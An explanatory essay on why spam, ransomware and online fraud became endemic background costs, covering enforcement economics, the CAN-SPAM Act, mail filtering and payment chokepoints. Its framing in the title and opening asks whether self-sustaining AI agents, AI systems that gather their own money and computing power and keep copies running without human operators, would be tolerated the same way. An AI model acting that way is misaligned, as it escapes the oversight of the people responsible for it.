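# How societies came to live with spam, ransomware and cybercrime, and whether self-sustaining AI agents would be absorbed the same way

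## What it means for an online harm to become a background cost

Spam, robocalls, ransomware and online fraud are four ways of abusing communication networks, mostly for money. Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually advertising or a lure for a scam. A robocall is an automatically dialed phone call that plays a recorded or synthetic voice. Pharmacies and schools make robocalls too, so only the unlawful ones are a problem. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. Online fraud is the use of deception over the internet to get money or the means to take it, as when a thief poses as a bank and asks for a password.

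Most countries have laws that forbid or restrict spam, ransomware and other cybercrime, and few people defend them, but they continue. In response, email providers have built filters, insurers have written policies to cover losses, firms have hired specialists to negotiate with extortionists, and many people have stopped answering calls from unknown numbers. This history bears on whether societies would adapt in the same way to self-sustaining AI agents, which are AI systems that obtain their own money and computing power and keep themselves or their copies running without a human operator. The answer depends on what this adaptation consists of and why it happened in the older cases.

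### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that society has learned to live with spam can mean any of four things. It can mean only that spam persists, which can be checked by counting messages. It can also mean that filters keep most spam away from most people, that people deal with it by routine and without alarm or much thought, or that they accept it.

One of these can easily occur without the others. An email provider can hide nearly all spam from its users while spammers send as much as ever. A hospital may have a ransomware plan, an insurance policy and a negotiator's phone number, and still have directors who regard every attack as an outrage. Accepting a harm can mean thinking it legitimate or merely thinking it inevitable. Almost nobody thinks ransomware is legitimate, but an official who thinks it is inevitable has reason enough to stop trying to end it.

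An endemic harm persists at a roughly steady or recurring level, and nobody in charge expects it to end. Containment means keeping a harm away from most potential victims, or limiting its damage, while its source continues. Suppression means cutting the harm at its source until it is rare. Normalization means that people come to treat a harm as an ordinary cost instead of a wrong to be ended. A harm can be endemic without being normalized if people keep fighting it and keep failing.

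### Endemic does not mean mild

The word "endemic" comes from epidemiology, and people outside the field often find it reassuring. The US National Library of Medicine defines it as the constant presence of a disease or infectious agent in a given area or population group, or the disease's usual prevalence there. The definition does not depend on severity. Malaria is endemic in much of Africa and killed an estimated 627,000 people worldwide in 2020, a figure that *Public policy (not the coronavirus) should shape what endemic means* (Mendoza, Hartigan-Go and colleagues, 2022) cites to make this point.

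An endemic disease can also surge. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that Namibia had recorded more than 122,000 malaria cases by early September 2026. The country's health minister called this a heightened outbreak of a disease "stubbornly endemic" in 10 of its 14 regions. Policy can also lower the level of disease. Mendoza and colleagues argue that governments partly choose how much of a disease their people live with, and that they remain accountable for that choice after declaring the disease endemic. If a government fails to contain a surge, or decides not to try, the burden most likely shifts to the poorest households.

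A harm can be severe and still seem normal to the people who live with it. Paré Toé, Skovmand and colleagues (2009), in *Decreased motivation in the use of insecticide-treated nets*, studied Soumousso, a village in Burkina Faso where one person could receive up to 500 infected mosquito bites a year. The researchers gave free bednets to all 455 family compounds, and medical staff explained that malaria can kill. During the first year's rainy season, one person in three stopped using the net. Villagers told interviewers that everybody gets malaria, that every household knows how to treat it, and that it is "rarely serious". Familiarity was only part of the reason. Many villagers also blamed malaria on cold weather or certain foods, which a net can't protect against, and a net is a nuisance in a one-room house. Such attitudes did not keep Burkina Faso's malaria deaths from falling by 44 percent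 between 2024 and 2025, to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).

Public health makes a similar distinction between containment and suppression. The website of the CDC, the US public health agency, defines "control" of a disease as reducing it to "a locally acceptable level", and the reduction lasts only as long as the effort continues. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, and the people who decide may not be the people who fall ill. Smallpox, by contrast, was wiped out in the wild through international cooperation.

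### How normalization looks from outside

Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, gives the fullest account of how crime became normalized. In 1964 a British government paper, *The War Against Crime*, still assumed that police, penal treatment and research would reverse the post-war rise in offending. By the mid-1980s official documents stressed that government agencies could not control crime alone. Crime had become, in Garland's words, "an everyday risk to be assessed and managed", much like the risk from road traffic.

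Garland describes two adaptations that recur online. In the first, "responsibilization", the state urges property owners, shops and manufacturers to protect themselves, with steering locks or neighbourhood watch schemes, and coordinates their efforts. The second is "defining deviance down", a phrase borrowed from the American politician Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Police stop investigating offences that they are unlikely to solve and that the public considers a low priority, and police and prosecutors deal with many minor offences by a caution or a fixed penalty instead of prosecution.

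This differs somewhat from the "normalization of deviance" that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, managers there came to treat a recurring fault in a seal as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan studied an organization that drifted from its own safety rules. With spam or ransomware, outsiders cause the harm, and the drift occurs among the people who respond to it.

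Five signs suggest that normalization is under way, though each has other possible causes.

- The law regulates the activity instead of forbidding it. It sets conditions, such as a label or a way to opt out, under which the activity may continue.
- The harm has a market price. Insurers quote a premium against it, or victims and attackers settle near a going rate. (The price of a stolen card number on a criminal market is a different matter. It shows that thieves are well organized, and says little about anyone else.)
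- Victims seldom report it. This is a weak sign, because silence can be strategic. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), points out that banks hide fraud losses for fear of scaring customers away from online banking, and that other firms worry about their reputation and share price.
- Budgets carry a line for it every year. Cities also pay for fire brigades without shrugging at arson, so it matters whether the money goes to absorbing losses or to stopping their cause.
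- Outrage fades. Here Garland's history is a caution, since British ministers kept announcing harsh new punishments in the same years in which their departments were quietly adapting to high crime. He reads the harshness as a denial of the state's limits. Loud condemnation can therefore sit on top of a thoroughly normalized harm.

### Rational tolerance

Why would a harm that nearly everyone dislikes settle at a steady level? One answer is that getting rid of the rest would cost too much. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that dates from 1968, put the question in a form he admitted was strange: "how many offenses should be permitted"? His method was to write down everything that crime costs a society and look for the lowest total:

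L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

L is the total loss and O is the number of offences. D is the net damage, which is the harm from offences minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of police and courts, which rises with p, the probability that an offence ends in a conviction. The last term is the cost of punishment. Each convicted offender receives a penalty f, and b converts that penalty into a cost to society. For a fine, b is about zero, because the money only changes hands. For prison, b is more than one, because the prisoner bears the penalty and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

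A government that cared only about deterrence could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1, set penalties above the gains from crime, and cut offences almost at will. Becker's objection is the cost. Leaving aside the cost of punishment, more enforcement is worthwhile only until the next dollar spent on it prevents just a dollar of harm.

An invented city has 1,000 frauds a year, each of which costs $1,000. A team of investigators costs $100,000 a year. The first team prevents 400 frauds, the second 250, the third 80 and the fourth 40, because each further team works on harder cases. For simplicity, this example leaves out the thieves' gains and the cost of punishing them.

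| Teams | Frauds left | Fraud losses | Cost of teams | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 600 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 2 | 350 | $350,000 | $200,000 | $550,000 |
| 3 | 270 | $270,000 | $300,000 | $570,000 |
| 4 | 230 | $230,000 | $400,000 | $630,000 |

The total cost is lowest with two teams, which leaves 350 frauds a year. A third team would cost $100,000 and save $80,000. Those frauds remain even though nobody in the city approves of fraud or has neglected a duty. The result also depends on the cost of enforcement. If better software halved the cost of a team, a third one would pay for itself and frauds would fall to 270.

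Moore applies the same reasoning to computer security and concludes that there is "an optimal level of insecurity". Online bank fraud would end if customers stopped banking online, but the extra cost of branch banking would be more than they now lose to thieves.

But this explanation fits almost any level of crime after the fact. Becker was mainly working out how much enforcement a society should buy, although he thought American policy on major felonies was broadly consistent with his model. The persistence of a crime does not show that anyone calculated how much enforcement was worthwhile. For online crime, the data needed for that calculation were also missing. In 2009 the chief security officer of AT&T told the US Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year. Moore thought this was probably an extreme overestimate, but he could not give the true figure because the banks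 were not publishing their losses.

### Misplaced incentives

Becker's total adds up everyone's losses as if a single person paid them. Suppose instead that a bank in the invented city decides how many teams to hire, but bears only $200 of each $1,000 fraud while customers bear the rest. The first team would save the bank $80,000 and cost it $100,000, so the bank hires nobody. All 1,000 frauds go ahead, and the city loses $1,000,000 a year instead of a possible $550,000. The $800 per fraud that the bank ignores is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision.

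Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure computers to air pollution, because people who connect such machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. They cite the economist Hal Varian's point that a sensible consumer might pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk, but not to stop the same computer from attacking Microsoft's website. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, depends on machines whose owners have little reason to clean them up. The imbalance is especially large for spam, which Rao and Reiley estimate, in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), costs American firms and consumers about a hundred times what it brings in worldwide.

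Anderson and Moore's best evidence comes from cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with insisting that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that liability affects how well an organization spends its money as well as how much it spends.

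### Lack of reach

The remaining explanation is that police cannot identify the offenders, or know who they are but cannot arrest them because they live in a country that will not extradite them. In Becker's model, a penalty deters only if there is some chance of conviction, so harsher sentences do little to deter offenders who are so unlikely to be convicted.

Suppose the thieves in the invented city all work from abroad, and each team can prevent only 50 frauds. A team then costs $100,000 but saves only $50,000, so the city loses the least money by hiring none. The obstacle is another government's refusal to cooperate, although the figures alone make this look like rational tolerance. An extradition treaty might remove that obstacle, but a bigger police budget would not.

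Misplaced incentives also matter more when nobody can reach the offender. The people best able to stop the harm may then be intermediaries, such as internet providers or payment companies. Moore reports an argument by the legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner that the law should consider holding the intermediary liable in such cases, provided it is in a good position to detect or prevent the abuse. Without liability or some other stake in the outcome, an intermediary may have little reason to act.

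All three explanations can be partly true of the same harm, so the most useful evidence is how the harm responds when conditions change. If a society tolerates a harm rationally, the harm should shrink when detection or enforcement gets cheaper. If incentives are to blame, it should shrink when the loss is moved onto a party able to prevent it, even without new technology. If the problem is the limited reach of law enforcement, offenders should cluster in countries that leave them alone, and the harm should drop when one of those countries starts making arrests.

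## Email spam and the weak laws against it

Spam was a small part of email in the 1990s. It grew from an estimated 7 percent of all email in 2001 to more than half by late 2003, according to the U.S. Congress's findings in the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*. Senders pay almost nothing for each extra message.

Legislators had two main ways to respond. Under an opt-in rule, a business needs a person's consent before it sends advertising. Under an opt-out rule, it may send advertising until the person tells it to stop. If 1,000 businesses get hold of the same address, an opt-out rule lets each of them write to it at least once, and the owner has to refuse 1,000 times to stop them all.

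The European Union in 2002 and California in 2003 chose opt-in rules, which generally require senders to get consent before emailing advertisements. Congress chose opt-out, declaring that people may refuse "additional" advertising email from a sender who has already written to them. This lets senders email people the first time without consent.

### What the Act requires and permits

The Act covers any email whose main purpose is to advertise a product or service, whether the sender mails one person or a million. It puts these duties on the sender:

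- The header, which shows where a message came from, must not be false or misleading. This duty also covers receipts and other routine business mail.
- The subject line must not mislead the reader about the contents.
- The message must make clear that it is an advertisement, and must include a postal address and a working way to opt out.
- The sender must stop within 10 business days of an opt-out, and may not sell or pass on the address.
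- Sexual material needs a warning label in the subject line. Leaving it out can bring up to five years in prison.

A business that meets these conditions may send unsolicited advertising to anyone. A company that trades under several names can count as several senders, so a recipient may have to opt out of each. Using software to gather addresses from websites breaks the Act only if the message sent to them is unlawful for some other reason. Congress also denied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, the power to require a standard word such as "ADV" in ordinary advertisements. That label would have made them easy to sort automatically.

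One provision makes a business liable for spam that advertises it if the business knew or should have known about the spam, expected to profit and did nothing to prevent or report it. But the provision applies only to spam with false headers, and only the FTC can enforce it. Two years after the Act passed, the FTC had brought no cases under it. The agency found it easier to charge such businesses with procuring the spam.

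### Who may sue, and what became of state law

The FTC shares enforcement with other federal regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers. An attorney general can claim up to $250 for each unlawful message, and a provider can claim up to $25, or $100 if the header is false. Except in false-header cases, the law caps the basic award at $2 million for a state and $1 million for a provider, though a court can triple it for deliberate violations. At the maximum rates, a spammer reaches the state cap with 8,000 messages and the provider cap with 40,000, which are small numbers for a business that sends millions a day.

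People who merely receive spam cannot sue under the CAN-SPAM Act. A California law would have let them sue for damages of $1,000 a message. It banned unsolicited commercial email to or from California addresses and was due to start on January 1, 2004. CAN-SPAM took effect the same day and overrode state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception, so California's ban never came into force.

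Marketers had wanted federal law to override state spam laws. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*, a law firm's guide for businesses, called the California law "alarmingly broad" and named the override as the main reason the industry supported the federal law. When the FTC later asked for views, a trade group for email marketing firms praised the override for giving businesses a common set of rules. The California attorney general's office objected that it had lost state penalties that were easier to win in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, added that states react faster than the federal government to new consumer problems.

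Congress had a reasonable argument for a single national rule. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so an honest business cannot tell which state's law applies. A national opt-in rule would also have solved this problem, so the argument does not favor opt-out.

Whether individuals should be able to sue spammers was just as contentious. Jim Cashel, a lawyer interviewed in *The Web* (2005), urged the FTC to do more or Congress to let citizens sue. Senator John McCain had argued at a 2004 hearing that private suits would mostly burden legitimate businesses. He reasoned that individuals were unlikely to catch the spammers if companies and governments with vast resources could bring only eight spam cases in five months.

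### The do-not-email registry

Congress also told the FTC to draw up a plan for a national do-not-email registry and to explain any concerns about it. The do-not-call registry for telemarketing was the model. Americans had registered more than 61 million phone numbers there by May 2004, and in a poll that February, 92 percent of those who had signed up reported fewer calls. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against an email version because the agency thought it would fail to reduce spam and might increase it.

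The FTC's first objection to a do-not-email registry was that spammers would use it to find working addresses. Keeping the list secret would not prevent this. Under the usual proposal, a marketer would submit its mailing list, and the FTC would remove the registered addresses and return the rest. A spammer could submit a million guessed addresses and compare the two lists. Any address missing from the returned list would be a working one. Encrypting the entries would not help, because the spammer would still know which coded entry stood for which address. The FTC could plant decoy addresses to detect misuse, but by the time spam reached a decoy, the spammer would already have the working addresses.

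The second objection was that the FTC could rarely find the people who broke the rules. Phone companies record where a call comes from so that they can bill for it, but the email system checks only that the recipient's address is right, so a sender can falsify everything else. One large internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked about 2.6 million of them to 271 parties. It learned enough to sue or warn only 91 of them, and spent an average of 133 hours on each before any litigation.

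Business groups lobbied hard against a registry. Of the 7,147 public comments the FTC received, over 6,000 were form letters from members of the National Association of Realtors, who said a registry would burden honest firms and do little to stop abusive ones. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, shared the security objection and said it would tell its 42 million subscribers not to sign up if the FTC gave marketers copies of the list. The National Consumers League disagreed and expected heavy penalties to deter misuse.

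The FTC proposed starting with authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names, and reconsidering a registry only if spam remained a serious problem afterwards. It announced a summit on authentication for that autumn.

### Whether the Act reduced spam

In *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (December 2005), the FTC judged most of the law effective. It asked whether each provision had set good practice for legitimate marketers and whether it had made spammers easier to prosecute or sue, so a provision could pass both tests without reducing spam.

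The FTC did report that spam was levelling off. MX Logic, a company that sold email filtering, classed 67 percent of the mail it handled in the first eight months of 2005 as spam, down nine percent from a year earlier. The FTC's report attributed the drop in spam reaching inboxes to better filtering and blocking, and its press release also claimed that law enforcement had deterred spammers. But near the end of 2006, InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported an unprecedented flood of spam over the preceding months.

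Meanwhile, email users had begun to get used to spam. The share who told the Pew Internet & American Life Project that spam annoyed them fell from 77 percent in February 2004 to 67 percent in January 2005. Pew concluded that users were "settling into a level of discomfort with spam that is tolerable to them". The FTC welcomed this as a positive trend in its review, which is an early official record of spam becoming normal.

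*CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl 2009) is the most careful test of the Act's effect on spam volume. Kigerl analyzed 2,071,965 spam messages received between 1998 and 2008 by bait addresses, which are set up to attract spam. After allowing for the existing trend, he found no break in the monthly totals at January 2004. The share of spam that appeared to come from the United States did not change either. However, the standard error of the volume estimate is so large that the data are consistent with spam immediately falling or rising by half. The study is therefore good evidence that spam did not collapse, but only weak evidence against a modest effect.

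Kigerl's later work, which LSE (2015) published on its blog, covers 5.5 million messages up to November 2013. Spam volume again showed no obvious change when the Act took effect. But he found signs of deterrence when he compared spam with a monthly record of prosecutions, fines and detentions. The two results would be compatible if spammers ignored the law itself but responded somewhat when the authorities enforced it.

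Few spammers complied with the Act. Kigerl cites a hand check by Grimes, who found that 14.3 percent of unsolicited commercial messages met its requirements six months after it took effect, and 5.7 percent after two years. MX Logic found that 97 percent of such mail broke the law in 2004, according to Government Technology's *States, Companies Begin to Can Spam*, and that compliance never reached 1 percent in 2006. MX Logic had a commercial interest in bad news about spam, but Grimes also found low compliance.

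Established retailers behaved differently. In 2005, FTC staff signed up with 100 leading online merchants, all of which offered an opt-out. When the staff opted out, 89 percent of the merchants honored the request. This is the strongest evidence for the Act, although the FTC acknowledged that reputable retailers had followed these practices before the law required them.

The Act can also be defended because it gave prosecutors and providers a legal basis for bringing cases. By late 2005 they had brought more than 50 between them. A former AOL employee went to prison for 15 months for stealing customers' screen names and offering them to a spammer, and a man who had advertised timeshares through another company's computers received 12 months. Microsoft won a $7 million settlement from one defendant. But many defendants could not pay what they owed, and one FTC case ended with a $485,000 settlement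 and a suspended judgment of $5.9 million.

More recent enforcement has reached companies that are easy to find. In August 2024 Verkada, a maker of security cameras, agreed to pay $2.95 million, the FTC's largest penalty under the Act, for allegedly sending marketing emails without a way to opt out or to people who had already opted out. State law has also revived under the exception Congress left for deception. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court held that the state's email law covers any false or misleading information in a subject line, such as a false claim that a sale is about to end. Recipients can sue under that law for $500 a message. These developments restrain retailers and other known businesses but do little about spammers who hide behind hijacked computers.

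### Did opt-in countries receive less spam?

If weak American law had made spam endemic, countries with stricter rules should have had less of it. Article 13 of the EU's Directive 2002/58/EC requires prior consent for marketing email to individuals, though a firm may email its own customers about similar products if it offers an opt-out each time. Britain applied the rule from December 2003 but did not require consent for emails to corporate addresses.

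Spam in Britain kept rising. The filtering company Brightmail classed 54.9 percent of incoming British email as spam that December and 60.1 percent the following April. The FTC used these figures to argue against opt-in. Brightmail's figure for all email rose from 60 percent in January 2004 to 65 percent by September, according to Safari Books Online's *Appendix A. Epilogue* (2004). Four months of one company's data cannot settle whether the British rule worked, and nobody knows how fast spam there would have grown without it, but there is no sign that requiring consent kept spam out.

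This is partly because spam can come from anywhere, while a national rule binds only senders the country can find and punish. Most spam was also illegitimate under either kind of rule. In 2003 FTC staff examined more than 1,000 spam messages and judged that 84.5 percent were deceptive on their face or advertised an illegitimate product or service. An opt-in law would mainly have affected the remaining 15.5 percent. Some states already required the label "ADV" on advertising email, but only 2 percent of the sampled messages carried it.

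Filters explain better than laws do who received less spam. The FTC's 2005 review cites studies in which consumers in both Finland and Canada reported less spam and less annoyance with it, though Finland was under the EU's opt-in rule and Canada had no dedicated spam law at the time.

Canada's anti-spam law took effect in July 2014 and is stricter than the American one. Senders need consent, either express or implied by an existing business relationship, and companies risk penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars per violation. Parliament also gave recipients a right to sue, but the government suspended it a month before it was due to begin in July 2017, after businesses and charities objected.

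The evidence therefore suggests that spam persisted more because enforcers could not reach spammers than because the rules were weak. It does not show whether lawsuits by recipients would have helped. Spammers can hide, but many work for businesses that have to collect money from customers, and thousands of recipients with a right to damages might have found some of those businesses worth suing. The FTC's experience suggests that this would have been hard, because spammers and their clients used offshore banks and stolen card accounts to obscure the payments. California and Canada both passed opt-in laws that allowed such suits, but in both places the provision was blocked before anyone could use it.

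## How private filters contained email spam without stopping it

An email provider can filter out spam without knowing who the spammer is or which country they live in. It can judge a message by where it came from, which words it contains and how people reacted to earlier mail from the same sender. Providers could therefore act against spammers whom the police could not find.

### How mail filtering works

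A mail server gets the numerical IP address of another machine as soon as that machine connects. Organizations such as the nonprofit Spamhaus publish blocklists of IP addresses that have sent spam. The receiving server checks the address against a blocklist in a fraction of a second and can refuse a listed machine before accepting any text. List operators find many of these machines through bait email addresses, like the ones in Kigerl's study.

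Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how fast one such list worked. Every half hour they compared the machines in a botnet called Storm with the list, which held four to six million addresses. Of the 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the others were typically added within an hour and a half. But a list protects only the mail servers that consult it, and many smaller domains seemed to have no effective defence.

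Blocklists also led spammers to send through other people's machines, because a spammer who used a single server soon found it blocked everywhere. Kanich and colleagues credit blocklists with driving the growth of large botnets.

Mail that gets past the blocklist goes to a content filter. Early filters followed hand-written rules, such as rejecting certain phrases in the subject line, and spammers learned to avoid the phrases. In 1998 Mehran Sahami of Stanford and three Microsoft researchers proposed a statistical method in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, and the programmer Paul Graham made the idea popular with a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*. Someone first sorts a large number of old messages into spam and ordinary mail. The program counts how often each word appears in each pile, and then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that a new message is spam:

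odds after reading = odds before reading × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

For each word in the message, r is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the share of ordinary messages that contain it.

Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds before reading are 1 to 1. A message contains the word "refinance", which (in this invented example) appears in 2 percent of spam and 0.01 percent of ordinary mail. It also contains "Thursday", which appears in 1 percent of spam and 7.5 percent of ordinary mail. "Refinance" is 200 times likelier in spam, and "Thursday" is 7.5 times likelier in ordinary mail, so the new odds are

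1 × 200 × (1 / 7.5) ≈ 26.7

or about 27 to 1. As a probability, that is 26.7 / 27.7, or 96 percent.

Whether 96 percent is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unwanted advertisement wastes a second or two of the reader's time, but a lost job offer can do far more harm. Sahami and his colleagues therefore classified a message as junk only if the probability was above 99.9 percent. At that threshold, the example message reaches the inbox. One more word that is 40 times more common in spam would raise the odds to 1,067 to 1, and the filter would catch the message.

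The formula treats every word as independent evidence, but "credit" and "card" tend to appear together, so the filter counts one clue twice. This makes the probabilities too extreme, though the method still sorts mail well. A bigger problem is that spammers can pad a message with innocent words. Two more words like "Thursday" would cut the odds of spam in the example from 27:1 to about 1:2. Graham's answer was to train each filter on its owner's mail, because spammers can't easily guess which words are typical of one person's correspondence.

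Neither blocklists nor word counts can show who really sent a message. The authentication that the FTC had called for in 2004 eventually arrived as three standards that work together:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks it with a key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature also shows that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
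- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the domain that passes SPF or DKIM must match the one in the "From" line. The owner also publishes a request about mail that fails, which can be to deliver it anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

Authentication mainly gives the provider a reliable name under which to record a sender's behavior. It does not prove that the sender is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain and pass all three checks. Providers turn each sender's record into a reputation score. They keep the formulas secret, but the usual factors include how often recipients click "report spam", how suddenly the sender's volume has grown and how many messages go to nonexistent addresses.

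In February 2024 Google and Yahoo made much of this compulsory for bulk senders. Google requires anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use all three standards and put a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail. These senders must also act on unsubscribe requests within two days, much sooner than CAN-SPAM requires, and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. In May 2025 Microsoft began requiring the three standards for similar volumes of mail to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com. The companies can enforce their rules by refusing the mail, without finding the sender or going to court.

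### What spam earns and what it costs

Filters do not stop anybody from sending spam, and whether they discourage it depends on the spammer's income. The best measurement of that income comes from Kanich and colleagues, who took control of a small part of the Storm botnet. Storm's master servers issued orders, its worker machines sent the spam, and its proxy machines carried messages between them. The researchers ran eight proxies by deliberately infecting their own machines, then changed the links in the orders passing through so that the spam led to imitation websites they controlled. These sites looked real but took no card numbers and installed nothing harmful. Storm would have sent the spam anyway, so the experiment added none.

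Over 26 days, the workers sent almost 350 million of the altered messages for an online pharmacy, and 28 recipients tried to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The attempted purchases would have come to $2,731.88, nearly all of it for male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5 percent of the botnet, which implies sales of around $7,000 a day for the whole botnet. Running the campaign all year without a pause would have brought in about $3.5 million. The researchers warned strongly against applying their rate to other spam, and 28 attempted purchases are a very small sample.

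Sending that many messages through a hired spammer would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the sales, and the pharmacy typically keeps about half of those sales. Storm's owners were therefore probably running the campaign themselves, with the pay of a few programmers as their main cost. Kanich and colleagues found this encouraging, because a business with such thin margins might not survive a new defence.

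However, a botnet owner can respond to better filters by sending more spam at little extra cost. If a filter blocks half of the messages that used to arrive, a company that pays for postage may give up, but a spammer with a botnet can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues say that content filters did lead spammers to send more. Filters could thus clear inboxes while increasing the traffic that providers had to handle.

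Rao and Reiley's hundred-to-one ratio compares costs of almost $20 billion a year to American firms and consumers with worldwide revenue of about $200 million for spammers and the merchants they advertise. They estimate that the ratio of social cost to private gain is three times as high for spam as for car theft. The revenue figure is uncertain. An economist who discussed a draft of the paper put it at around $300 million in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), but costs would still far exceed revenue. The costs consist of users' time and anti-spam technology, and Rao and Reiley note that the total would be much higher without that technology.

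A gap this large makes it hard to argue that societies rationally choose to tolerate spam. Stopping it at the source would be worth billions of dollars a year, but no one knows how to do it. Two episodes tested whether cutting off a supplier would work.

### McColo and the banks

A chokepoint is a service that many offenders need and few suppliers provide. McColo, a hosting company in California, seemed to be one in 2008, because the controllers of several botnets used its servers to send commands. Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years, but it stayed online. Then the *Washington Post* investigated and showed its findings to the two firms that connected McColo to the internet. On November 11 both firms cut it off, and six major botnets lost contact with their controllers. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) reported the next day that spam had fallen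 drastically around the world. Google (2009) measured a drop of 70 percent.

The drop in spam lasted about four months. By January spam had risen 156 percent since November, which would put it at roughly three quarters of its old level. It had fully recovered by the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less mail, or were holding back to avoid drawing attention to a new host. Police who take down ransomware groups have seen similar rebounds.

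Even during the lull, some mail servers benefited less than others. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider could reject as many as 900,000 messages a day because their recipients did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the spam, because the botnets that stopped had been sending the spam that was easiest to detect. A server that relied only on blocklists therefore benefited less than the headlines suggested.

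Banks were a better target than hosting companies. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what happens after somebody clicks a link in spam. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, identified the businesses behind sites that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. In one case, a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a Russian domain name, which a server in China translated into the address of a machine in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. Ten days later, pills arrived from Chennai, India.

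The seller could have replaced most of these suppliers quickly. Domain names cost less than a dollar in bulk, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. A new bank account took far longer to arrange. Western customers mostly pay by Visa or Mastercard, so a merchant needs a bank to accept those payments, and few banks will knowingly serve such a risky business. Three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

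Brand owners then began to exploit this. An investigator places a test order to learn which bank takes the payment, and the brand owner complains to the card network, which can fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked the accounts of 40 sales operations over two years in *Priceless* (2012). When an account went out of use without a complaint, the seller's next payment went through the same bank in 67 of 185 cases, compared with 5 of 48 after a complaint. A seller that loses its bank probably also forfeits the revenue the bank held back to cover refunds and fines, which is often more than $1 million.

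Counterfeit software sellers fared worst. Complaints covered all of them and continued when they moved to new accounts. About 90 percent of these operations closed, according to Savage (2013), who worked on both payment studies. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one Russian-speaking marketer wrote on a forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software.

Online pharmacies suffered delays and losses, but complaints mostly forced them to change banks. After a complaint, 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts (13%) had no successor that could take a payment, compared with 26 of 141 (18%) without a complaint. Complaints therefore did not clearly put more pharmacies out of business, though the comparison is rough because the numbers are small and brand owners chose their targets.

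Pharmacies also learned to screen out investigators. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of their photo ID, which put off genuine buyers too. One marketer complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reported that payment processors that served counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspicious buyers.

Payment complaints have come closer to suppressing spam than any other measure, and they worked best when companies such as Microsoft had their own reasons to pay for the test purchases. They don't stop spam that doesn't rely on card payments, such as messages that steal passwords.

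### What users gained and gave up

Spam still made up 44.99 percent of worldwide email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), down from 56 percent in 2017 by the company's own count (Bisson, 2018). Most people see very little of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, up to 15 million such messages a day still get through. The 99.9 percent figure also doesn't account for wanted messages that land in the spam folder.

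Email remained usable, which was far from certain in 2003. But people who rarely see spam have little reason to demand that anyone stop it, and providers now pay to handle it, a cost that users do not see. Annoyance with spam was already falling in the Pew surveys of 2004 and 2005, and Congress has never replaced CAN-SPAM with a stricter law. Filters were probably not the only reason Congress didn't act, since legislators also had reason from experience to doubt that a stricter law would help.

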